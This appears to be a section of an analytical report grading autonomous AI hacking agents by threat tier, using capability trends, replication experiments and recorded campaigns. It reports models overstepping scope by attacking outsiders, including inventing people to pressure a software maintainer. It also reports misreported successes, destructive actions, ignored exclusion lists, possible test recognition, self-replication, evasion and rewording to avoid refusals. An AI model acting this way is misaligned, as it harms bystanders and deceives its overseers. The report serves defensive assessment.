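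*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

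Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend measured across the easier range may overstate how fast models will progress through longer tasks.

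AISI estimates a separate horizon for hacking. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. According to Help Net Security, the 4.7-month figure is for 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That limit is a fortieth of the 100 million tokens AISI allows on its 32-step range, so these horizons may understate what the same model could do for an operator who allows it more tokens.

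AISI's newest result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, does not give a time horizon. It describes AISI's hardest simulated network so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and whose designers did not deliberately plant a way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is strong evidence of depth, but to use it as evidence of persistence, an assessor would also need to know how long the runs lasted, how many did not complete, and why.

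### The March 2026 forecast

In March 2026, the HACCA report used both kinds of horizon to estimate when highly autonomous attackers might become feasible. It set the target at a 50% horizon of one month, or about 192 working hours, and extrapolated from the trends at the time. The right-hand column shows the same calculation with figures published since.

| Trend | March forecast | Same method, newer figures |
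| --- | --- | --- |
| Software tasks (METR) | From 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, doubling every seven months: late 2028 | From about 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months: mid-2027 |
| Hacking tasks (AISI) | From 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025, doubling every eight months: spring 2030 | From the same point, doubling every 4.7 months: spring 2028 |

The forecast's software trend would have reached about 20 hours by November 2026, so the reported working week is about twice as long as the trend predicted. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in between. The hacking row also combines a starting point measured at 50% reliability with a doubling time measured at 80%.

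Other forecasts from early 2026 also underestimated the pace of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the longest software horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. The longest reported horizon is about 40 hours. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected rivals to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up.

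The 2028 to 2030 estimate therefore now looks late for the ability it measured. But a one-month horizon may not be enough to make an agent a HACCA, since it covers less than half of one OC3 team member's share of the work. Reaching the full 480 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or about five months at METR's current pace.

The kind of work matters more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. Making up a factor of 33 would take five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Intrusions probably fall between benchmarks and real work, since an agent can easily check whether a password works but not whether a defender is watching.

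The HACCA report warned that such a system would arrive only when its slowest-developing ability was good enough, and that neither set of tasks covers long-term secrecy or the coordination of many agents. An assessor can reasonably plan for agents to have the necessary technical skill in 2027 or 2028 without assuming that they will have the other abilities by then.

### What an agent needs when nobody helps

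The report groups those other abilities into five operating tactics. Whether an agent has an operator determines how many of these tactics it has to manage itself.

| Tactic | With an operator | Without an operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up and maintaining infrastructure | The operator can do this in advance | The agent has to do it |
| Coordinating instances | The agents need this unless the operator directs each one | The agents need it |
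| Acquiring computing power and money | The operator can pay | The agent has to find both |
| Avoiding detection and shutdown | The agent has to stay unnoticed, but the operator can restart it | The agent has to stay unnoticed and restore itself |
| Adapting and improving | The agent has to get round obstacles, but the operator can supply upgrades | The agent has to do both |

A criminal's fleet of agents could run for a year without finding its own hosting or funding. It would fail the survival test in the first table if evaluators tested the agents alone but pass if they let the operator take part, so evaluators should note in the persistence record whether the operator was included.

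Hosting is likely to be a serious obstacle for an agent operating on its own. According to the report, the first model capable of running a HACCA will probably need tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Smaller models need far less computing power, and researchers have already shown one copying itself from machine to machine.

### Agents that hack and copy themselves

Early tests measured separate parts of replication. In 2025, Black and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 20 families of tasks covering how an agent might obtain resources, copy model weights, install them on new machines and persist there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when it had ten tries at each task, which could mean it succeeded on only about 7% of individual tries. Agents in these tests could rent cloud servers but failed the identity checks that some providers require.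 The same year, Pan and colleagues gave a small open model direct access to the destination, and it copied itself in 70% of runs.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) added a break-in to the self-replication test. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, put an agent on one machine and a vulnerable web application on another. In a single prompt, the researchers told the agent to break in, obtain login details, and install a working copy of a model and its supporting software on the target. A run succeeded if the copy answered queries. Palisade tested four openly downloadable Qwen models, which copied themselves, and several commercial models, which copied Qwen because they have no access to their own weights.

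| Model | Runs without a refusal | Full control of target | Working copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of its runs, and the older GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did.

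The Claude results show why depth and persistence need separate entries. All three versions took over almost every target, so their hacking skill on this test was nearly equal. Opus 4.5 then started a model server in 26 runs, but only six of those servers answered queries. Opus 4.6 started one in 34 runs, and 29 answered. Most of the improvement was in the sustained work of installation. Many Qwen runs failed when the agent handed the copying to a second agent. Palisade had split the job to avoid filling the first agent's context window, but full windows and transfer timeouts still caused many of the later failures.

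Palisade also tested whether a copy could repeat the process. In the laboratory set-up, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against a second target in 9% of runs and against a third in 6%, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, using a different weakness each time. It took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. This was one successful chain, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

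The targets were easy to break into because each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where the web application could reach them, which is rare in practice. Palisade also gave the agent the target's address and made sure the target had a suitable graphics processor. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its first 124 runs, and counting those refusals lowers its overall success rate from 19% to 7%. But an operator could often avoid a refusal by rewording the request.

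When Opus 4.6 succeeds, the new copy is a Qwen model with Qwen's weaker abilities, so the 81% rate applies only to the first generation. Nobody tried to delete the copies, so the experiment measured how fast agents can replace themselves under good conditions, but not whether they would survive an active defence.

### When replacements outpace losses

Suppose defenders remove each instance at an average rate of r per day, and each instance produces b new ones per day. If both rates stay constant, a fleet that starts with N₀ instances has, after t days,

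N(t) = N₀e^((b − r)t)

With r = 0.2, an instance lasts five days on average. A fleet of 100 then develops as follows:

| Replacements per instance per day (b) | After 10 days | After 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | Fewer than 1 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 272 | About 2,000 |

Whether the fleet survives depends on whether b exceeds r, and its starting size matters little. At b = 0.1, the expected number of instances falls to one after 46 days for a fleet of 100 and after 69 days for a fleet of 1,000. A shrinking fleet can still outlast an OC2 operation, which runs for several weeks, so an assessor shouldn't treat a month of activity as proof that the agents can replace themselves.

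Palisade's success rates indicate how many suitable machines an instance would have to find for b to balance r = 0.2. At the 6% rate for third targets, it would need 3.3 a day. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33%, it would need about one every 40 hours. Each successful copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, so the supply of suitable machines would limit growth long before copying speed did.

Small fleets can also die out by chance, even when they are expected to grow on average. If instances are lost and replaced independently, a fleet that starts with one instance, with b = 0.3 and r = 0.2, has a probability of r/b, or 67%, of eventually dying out. The probability is 13% for a fleet that starts with five instances and practically zero for one that starts with 100.

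In practice, removals are unlikely to be independent or to happen at a constant rate. Once defenders learn to recognise one copy, they can search for the rest, so r may jump just as the fleet becomes large enough to notice. A survival test should therefore include at least one sudden loss of many instances as well as the steady removals.

The assessor also has to find out who is replacing lost instances. An operator who launches 20 new instances a day will keep a fleet at about 100 indefinitely when r = 0.2, even if the agents never copy themselves. To the victim, that fleet looks as durable as one that replaces its own losses, but it would shrink to 14 instances within ten days if the operator stopped launching new ones.

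## Failures that human attackers do not share

A human attacker's mistakes are evidence of their skill. Someone who loses a password they stole an hour ago, or types the same failed command ten times, is probably an amateur, and an assessor can expect the rest of the operation to be amateurish too. AI agents make these mistakes while doing other things that few professionals can manage. An assessor who judged them the same way would underestimate their skill from these mistakes and overestimate it from others.

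The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks published in February, found that agents could not reliably carry out long attacks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. It reported no known case of a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The February finding no longer holds in general, but some of the failures behind it have lasted longer than others.

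### Invented results

Agents sometimes report successes that never happened. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three hacking systems 20 tasks that each involved exploiting a publicly known flaw, and audited all 360 runs by hand. The systems reported 132 successes, but only 69 were valid. In one run the target returned an error message, and the agent carried on as if its command had worked. Because each system judges its own work, nothing corrects a wrong idea of what success looks like.

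The audit used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which are now old models. The tendency also varies between models. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 100 runs by each of four models against a single target. A Qwen model declared the attack complete too early in 52 of its runs, while Claude and Gemini never did.

False reports matter more when successes are rare. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, about 22% of failed runs ended in a false claim of success. If a fleet with that rate makes 10,000 attempts on hard targets and 1% succeed, its operator receives 100 true reports and about 2,140 false ones, and may not have the labour to sort them. An assessor who counted successes from the agents' logs would overstate the fleet's results more than twentyfold. Assessors should therefore check any success that affects a placement against the victims' records.

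Newer models seem to misrepresent their work less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports. Nobody has published the same comparison for hacking tasks.

### Losing track of the operation

An attack depends on carrying information from one stage to the next. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analyses 200 failed runs and describes agents that found login details early but had lost them by the time they needed them. Others completed individual stages but could not connect them. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) reports an agent that overlooked the answer it was looking for because the answer was in the middle of a long output. As tasks grew longer, agents also repeated finished stages and raised false alarms about results they already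 had.

This failure limits how long an operation an agent can complete, and the repeated work gives defenders more chances to notice the agent. It can also mislead an investigator, because forgotten passwords and duplicated steps look like the work of an OC1 attacker, even if one of those steps took great skill.

The two papers differ on how easy this is to fix. *Staying on the Attack Path* presents Intentest, a system that keeps a structured record of the operation. Intentest's few remaining failures were mostly on expert-level tasks that combine several flaws. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* gives less reason for optimism, since its second category of failure, poor search strategy and state management, persisted even when agents had the tools and knowledge they needed. The completed ranges are some evidence that the problem can be fixed, because an agent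 can't finish a 32-step attack without keeping track of what it has found. But *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that frontier systems still struggled with long chains of steps after getting in, and that their results varied a lot from run to run.

### Failing to recover from simple errors

In two-thirds of the failed runs that Yu and colleagues examined, the agent repeated an action that had already failed in the same run. In one run, the agent kept submitting the same edit to a file after receiving an error message with an explicit instruction to stop.

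This failure has declined most clearly. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older agent with its modern, autonomous version on two practice machines. The older agent failed all three of its runs, in one case after about ten rounds of guessing passwords, and the modern version succeeded in all twelve. The machines were easy and the runs were few, but a harder test gives a similar result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59% on CyScenarioBench, where an agent has to recover from setbacks to complete a long operation.

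Astra was little better than Sol at avoiding detection, however. It scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for Sol, and neither model solved any challenge at the highest difficulty. *AgentCyberRange* likewise found that agents left warning signals when they faced defences. Stealth is one of the main things that distinguish OC3 and OC4 operations from simpler ones, so better recovery alone doesn't justify raising an agent's tier.

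### Doing far more than the task needs

Professional attackers tend to do the minimum that works, because effort takes time. An agent has much less reason to stop there. Three of the 14 experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* assessed which behaviour would distinguish an autonomous agent from a person using AI, and all three considered the agent's output the most reliable sign. One gave the example of disguising malicious code. A person might scramble one function and rename a few variables, while an agent might scramble the entire codebase, as thoroughly as a state team would.

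Two of the three also described agents using great skill to pursue trivial goals. One suggested that a rogue agent might consistently work at OC5 level, in RAND's classes, in pursuit of something insignificant. The break-in at Hugging Face a month later roughly fits this description, since the agents used advanced techniques against a company to get the answers to a test.

None of the three treated round-the-clock activity as a reliable sign of an AI agent. Human attackers already randomise the timing of their tools to avoid detection, and an agent could just as easily limit its activity to office hours. It might even look human unintentionally if it split a long task into ordinary steps.

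Three people made these judgements before anyone had confirmed a rogue attack. Security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, so there is little data to check the ranking against. The signs may also reveal less than the experts hoped. A mismatch between skill and goal is better evidence that a capable model carried out the attack than that it had no operator, because a teenager using a frontier model to attack a school's timetable would produce the same mismatch.

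Analysts classifying an attacker may overestimate its resources if they treat thoroughness as evidence of a large staff. Thorough work takes humans many hours, but an agent can do it for the price of some extra tokens.

Agents that go further than their task requires can also do damage that nobody wanted, as when Amazon's coding agent deleted a live system to fix a bug. OpenAI tested for this in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Without a policy on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour on coding tasks to overeagerness and to a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. These rates may not carry over to an agent that a criminal has told to cause harm, because its instructions are very different.

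### Exceeding the instructed scope

Agents that no longer give up at the first obstacle try other approaches, some of which affect people who have nothing to do with the task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute gave to agents with internet access in July. In ten of 122 runs, the agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused.

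AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. But the behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then built 100 simulated versions of the situation and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

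| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given in runs without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
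| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into or expected practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same disposition might have gone ahead.

Anthropic's newer models look much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't say why. The models may have become more careful, or better at recognising when they are being tested. They raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure may not reflect how it would behave on a real network, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

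In OpenAI's own test of the same kind of failure, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to a company statement quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote in a comment quoted by Transformer that such drops to near zero seemed to indicate "papering over specific problems". Astra's results in AISI's scenarios support him, because a model that had learned to respect scope in general should have done well on both tests.

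Clear instructions greatly reduce attacks. In a September AISI test reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. At the lower rate, if 1,000 instances each ran the task once, about four would still attack outsiders. Mythos 5 was less responsive to instructions. Researchers resumed its original attack in simulation, adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to its notes and making 16 other edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which forgetting can't explain because the warning was in its notes.

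Schemes that sort human attackers into tiers are based on the assumption that attackers put their effort into targets they value. A volunteer who maintains a small software project could reasonably have planned for OC1 or OC2 attackers, but instead faced a persistent, personalised deception because an agent had decided that the project might help it with something else. The agent's straying also made the operation easier to stop, because its use of an anonymity network set off an alert and AISI shut down every run within an hour.

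### The same weakness in every copy

Copies of one model share its limits and can also make the same mistakes. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, the system repeated a mistake from an earlier run of the same task in 35.7% of the failed runs, although the runs were independent. The true overlap is probably higher, since the first run of each task had no earlier one to repeat.

Success rates show the same pattern. PentestGPT, one of the three systems, succeeded in 25% of single runs with GPT-5.1. If its chances had been equal on every task and every try, it would have solved about 58% of the tasks within three tries, but it solved only 35%. EnIGMA, another system using the same model, solved 45% against an expected 49%. The software around a model may therefore affect how much its copies duplicate each other, although 20 tasks are too few to be sure.

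A weakness shared by every copy of a model helps defenders who find it. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task could find a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests for private data. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. A defender who left similar bait for a fleet of Sol agents might divert half of them with a single text, which would not work on half the staff of an intelligence service. GPT-6 Astra followed none of the instructions, so this trick may already be obsolete, but copies of Astra will still share any other weaknesses the model has.

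The same uniformity can increase the harm. If a popular model tends to attack bystanders, so will the agents that thousands of unrelated operators run on it. Several could fail in similar ways in the same week, and investigators might reasonably mistake these failures for one large, coordinated campaign and classify it as OC4.

### Dependence on a few model providers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, and says the provider can easily disrupt it by suspending the attacker's account. Ordinary outages can also stop an agent. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Claude failed in 39 of 100 runs, every time because of errors on Anthropic's servers, although only 8% of its requests met one. An operator could prevent many of these failures by having the software wait and try again,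 but that wouldn't restore a suspended account.

An agent's dependence on a model provider can also reveal it. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that a frontier-level model needs at least eight to 16 graphics processors, which few attackers have. Most therefore have to send their agents' requests to a provider, and he called monitoring that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." Monitoring works less well in an office where hundreds of employees use the same providers all day.

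Attackers can avoid relying on a provider by running a downloadable model on their own machines, and these models are improving. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that autonomous intrusion into weakly defended company networks is no longer confined to a few closed models. The downloadable Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous best downloadable model, though it remains well behind the best closed models. An operator therefore has to choose between the most skilled model and protection from being cut off, unless it is a state with its own frontier model and data centres. An assessor should record which model a fleet uses and who hosts it, and shouldn't combine a closed model's skill with a self-hosted model's durability in one placement.

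### Why one tier cannot show both effects

Most of these failures make an agent less dangerous to its intended target. Three of them can also make it more dangerous, often to someone else:

| Failure | How it lowers the threat | How it raises the threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented results | The operator chases false successes | – |
| Losing track of the operation | The agent wastes stolen access and repeats noisy steps | – |
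| Failing to recover | The attack stalls | – |
| Doing too much | Defenders have more traces to find | The agent causes damage that nobody intended |
| Exceeding the scope | The agent attracts attention | People outside the operation become targets |
| Shared weakness | One countermeasure can stop many copies | One defect can cause harm in many places |
| Provider dependence | A provider can cut off the whole fleet | – |

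Suppose two agents each break into their assigned target in 10% of runs. One never attacks anyone else, while the other attacks an outsider in 12% of runs, as Astra did without explicit limits. The target's owner faces the same threat from both and could sensibly put them in the same tier. But over 1,000 runs, the second agent would also attack outsiders about 120 times. Moving it up a tier would lead the target's owner to buy defences against skills the agent doesn't have, while leaving it in the same tier would give outsiders no warning.

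Adjusting an agent's tier in both directions is worse. An assessor might lower the tier because the agent is noisy and raise it because the agent strays from its instructions, and the changes would cancel out. The agent would then share a tier with a quiet, obedient agent, even though defending against each requires almost opposite measures.

Better models have mostly reduced the failures that protect the intended target, such as stalling on errors and losing track. Progress on straying is less certain, because the apparent improvement may partly come from models recognising tests. More capable models won't remove shared weaknesses, since every copy of a model has the same ones. An operator can reduce the overlap by mixing several models, but some will be weaker than the best.

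The number of failures may rise even as the failure rate falls. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of Sol's responses and 0.063% of Astra's. An operator who responds to that improvement by running three times as many instances would see more incidents than before.

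## Testing the tiers on recorded campaigns

When people launch agents against real victims, an assessor can use RAND's classes to grade both what the people could have done without AI and what the agents achieved. The operator grade covers the skill, staff, money and access the people had without AI. The results grade is the class of human operation, with its usual tools and scripts, normally needed to do the hardest thing the campaign did to any one victim. Neither grade depends on the number of victims, because RAND doesn't raise an attacker's class for hitting more targets.

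If the results grade is higher, the agents probably supplied ability that the operator lacked. If it is lower, the operator may have held something back, or the agents may be worse than the staff they replaced. Both grades are judgements from incomplete evidence, and the next class up or down is often defensible too.

### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts on roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) lists technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government among the targeted sectors, and says Anthropic attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got Claude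 to cooperate by posing as a security firm running authorised tests.

People chose the targets and approved the step from studying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

That figure measures labour, whereas autonomy is a share of decisions. Anthropic's public announcement mentioned perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. If people made five decisions and Claude made 1,000 smaller ones, people would have made only about 0.5% of the total. But those five included every decision about whether to escalate the attack. An assessor should therefore record which decisions people kept, because neither percentage shows this.

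Claude did its hardest work inside the victims' networks. It used stolen passwords to reach further systems, and at one technology company it searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. The group relied mostly on open-source tools and wrote little malware of its own. Anthropic's investigation, in which it mapped the operation and closed accounts, lasted ten days, but the attackers may have started well before it.

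Claude also reported having passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. At its busiest, it made several requests a second, far more than a person could type.

The operator grade is OC4 if the group belonged to a leading intelligence service, or OC3 if it was a contractor with a limited brief. The choice of tool favours OC3, because a service with a top-priority target would be very unlikely to send its commands through an American company that can read them and close the account. The results also fit OC3. Ten professionals with standard tools could plausibly break into several large organisations in a few months, and nothing Anthropic described required a supply of unknown flaws or access prepared over years.

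On this reading, the agents saved a capable group a lot of work without letting it do anything new. Anthropic is the only source for the campaign and did not name the victims, so outsiders can't judge how well defended the victims were.

### The FortiGate campaign

The operator in the next case was much weaker. Amazon's security staff found that someone had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by the security company Fortinet, in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. eSecurity Planet's *AWS Threat Intel Finds 600+ FortiGate Devices Hit* reports that Amazon believes the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group who wanted money.

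Getting in took almost no skill. The attacker looked for firewalls with management pages open to the internet and only a weak password protecting them, and broke into about 15 devices a day over 39 days. The count includes only successful break-ins, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate, and one organisation may own several of the devices.

The harder steps came afterwards. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), AI tools helped the attacker break into Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions on most corporate Windows networks, and steal password databases. The attacker also tried to get into backup servers. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that the attacker used standard open-source tools at this stage and tried to exploit known flaws in the backup software.

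Amazon gives no percentage for the human share. The attacker used commercial AI services to plan, manage and carry out the attacks. CJ Moses, the Amazon security chief who published the findings, credits the success to "AI-augmented efficiency and scale", which suggests that a person remained in charge and used AI at each stage. Of the campaigns with a known operator, this one is probably closest to a directed attack.

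Moses also reports the attacker's main failure. On meeting hardened systems, the attacker "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting".

The operator grade is OC1 because Amazon calls the attacker unsophisticated and RAND puts even experienced hackers in that class when they attack whatever happens to be open, although thirty-nine days is longer than RAND allows for OC1. The results grade is OC2. RAND's experts rated OC2 attackers above amateurs at expanding access they already had, and a broadly capable professional could take over the accounts of a poorly defended network within weeks. AI therefore seems to have raised this operator by about one class.

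Neither grade reflects the 600 devices. If a professional would have needed one working day for each device by hand, the campaign did 4,800 hours of work, the same amount assumed earlier for an OC3 operation. If each device would have taken an hour, the total is less than four staff months, so labour is no better a guide here than it was for the hypothetical fleet.

Amazon is the only investigator behind all three news accounts.

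### Hundreds of agents against PaperCut

PaperCut makes print-management software that many schools and offices use. On 31 August 2026, four days after two serious flaws in the software became public, an attacker began work on a campaign. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, later investigated it. The attacker ran hundreds of agents on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek instead of OpenAI's own.

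Before attacking anyone, the agents practised in the attacker's laboratory on a copy of the vulnerable software and an Active Directory server until the exploit ran and produced passwords. Meanwhile, the attacker compiled a list of real targets from an internet scanning service. The campaign then compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 named organisations in 48 countries.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the campaign went from an empty workspace to its first real victim in under four hours. The next morning, the campaign broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

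That is one every 2.4 seconds. Hundreds of agents working in parallel might manage that rate, but files recovered by a second investigator, Blackpoint Cyber, suggest a simpler explanation. Its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how the research turned within hours into a multithreaded tool, an ordinary program that handles many targets at once. The agents probably wrote much of that program, which then carried out many of the break-ins. The 395 break-ins therefore add little to the results grade.

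Events inside the networks are better evidence of the agents' ability. SC Media quotes GreyNoise's finding that the attacker became domain administrator at only 12 of the victims. A domain administrator controls the accounts and computers on a Windows network. Gaining that control took seven minutes from first access at one American high school, and five minutes in the fastest case.

Twelve out of 395 is 3%. This is only a rough success rate, because some print servers may have had no useful connection to the rest of the network and the agents may not have attempted a takeover everywhere. It is still one of the few published figures that separate depth from throughput within a single campaign.

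#### What the operator controlled

Ezra and Zhang attribute the campaign to a single operator, who set the goal and supplied a list of 28 countries to avoid. The agents ignored the list. GreyNoise confirms that the operator explicitly tried to exclude some entities from the campaign. In Blackpoint Cyber's reconstruction, the operator also interrupted the work.

The agents strayed from their instructions, as AISI had seen in tests, but this time in a criminal campaign. Such straying makes attribution less reliable, because investigators often infer where attackers live, or who protects them, from the countries they don't attack. Looking for gaps in a list of the PaperCut victims would have revealed what the agents did, but little about what the operator wanted.

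The recovered files also include evidence of persistence: code that classified failures and retried, and timestamped records that saved the project's state. The campaign could therefore recover from some errors and keep track of its progress, but ordinary software did at least part of that work. A model's poor memory is less of a handicap to an operator whose agents can write such software.

In RAND's scheme, one person without major infrastructure or inside access can only be OC1 or OC2. The evidence doesn't settle which, because an expert who leaves everything to agents produces much the same files as a novice who does. Judged by its results, the campaign rates OC2. Writing an exploit from a recent disclosure used to take considerable skill, and RAND's experts scored OC2 attackers low on exploiting flaws that victims had not fully patched. But security researchers, including staff at the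 company Huntress, used language models to build working PaperCut exploits within a day of disclosure (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The attacker also took over poorly defended targets, many of them schools.

### exploit_agent and what "first" means

Google found an operation with even less human involvement. The 16 November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main example is exploit_agent, a system researchers discovered on a server its operator had left open to the internet.

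exploit_agent connects several agents to both frontier models and models on local machines. It watches popular web software for security updates. When one appears, it compares the code before and after, works out which flaw the update fixes, writes an exploit for it and runs the exploit against sites that have not yet updated. The operator doesn't have to approve any of this.

The server also held stolen data, mostly from French websites in media, entertainment and education. It also contained scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker run commands on a hacked web server. One script deleted the webshells of rival attackers.

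Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the operation as the first that AI ran from end to end without a human in the loop. The sentence he quotes from Google is narrower, referring to threat actors who "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop. Exploitation is only the fourth of the seven stages of an intrusion. If a person later ran the password and webshell scripts by hand, the headline would be false even though Google's sentence was true.

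Anthropic described the campaign it disclosed as the first reported "AI-orchestrated" espionage campaign, meaning that AI did most of the tactical work while people authorised each escalation. This criterion is weaker than Google's, which the campaign would not meet.

Hugging Face had already used the phrase "end to end" in July to describe the break-in by OpenAI's agents. This is consistent with Google's claim, which concerns threat actors who set out to attack someone, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. An assessor who reads "first fully autonomous attack" should ask which stages the claim covers and whether it requires a hostile operator, since the date of the first attack is July or November depending on the answer.

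In Google's case, someone built the system, connected the models and paid for them or stole access. They probably also chose the kind of software to watch, and may have chosen to target French victims. After that, people apparently made none of the decisions between a software update and an attack. This makes exploit_agent a clear case of delegation, with an operator who could presumably switch it off.

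Google has not named a group or a state. It describes the operators as Russian-speaking based on comments in the code, including an instruction to enter access keys there and "not in the chat". A coding assistant could have written that line, though presumably for someone who reads Russian.

Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system breached. It is also unclear how long the system ran, though Google had seen no fully autonomous pipeline in real attacks when it published its previous edition in September.

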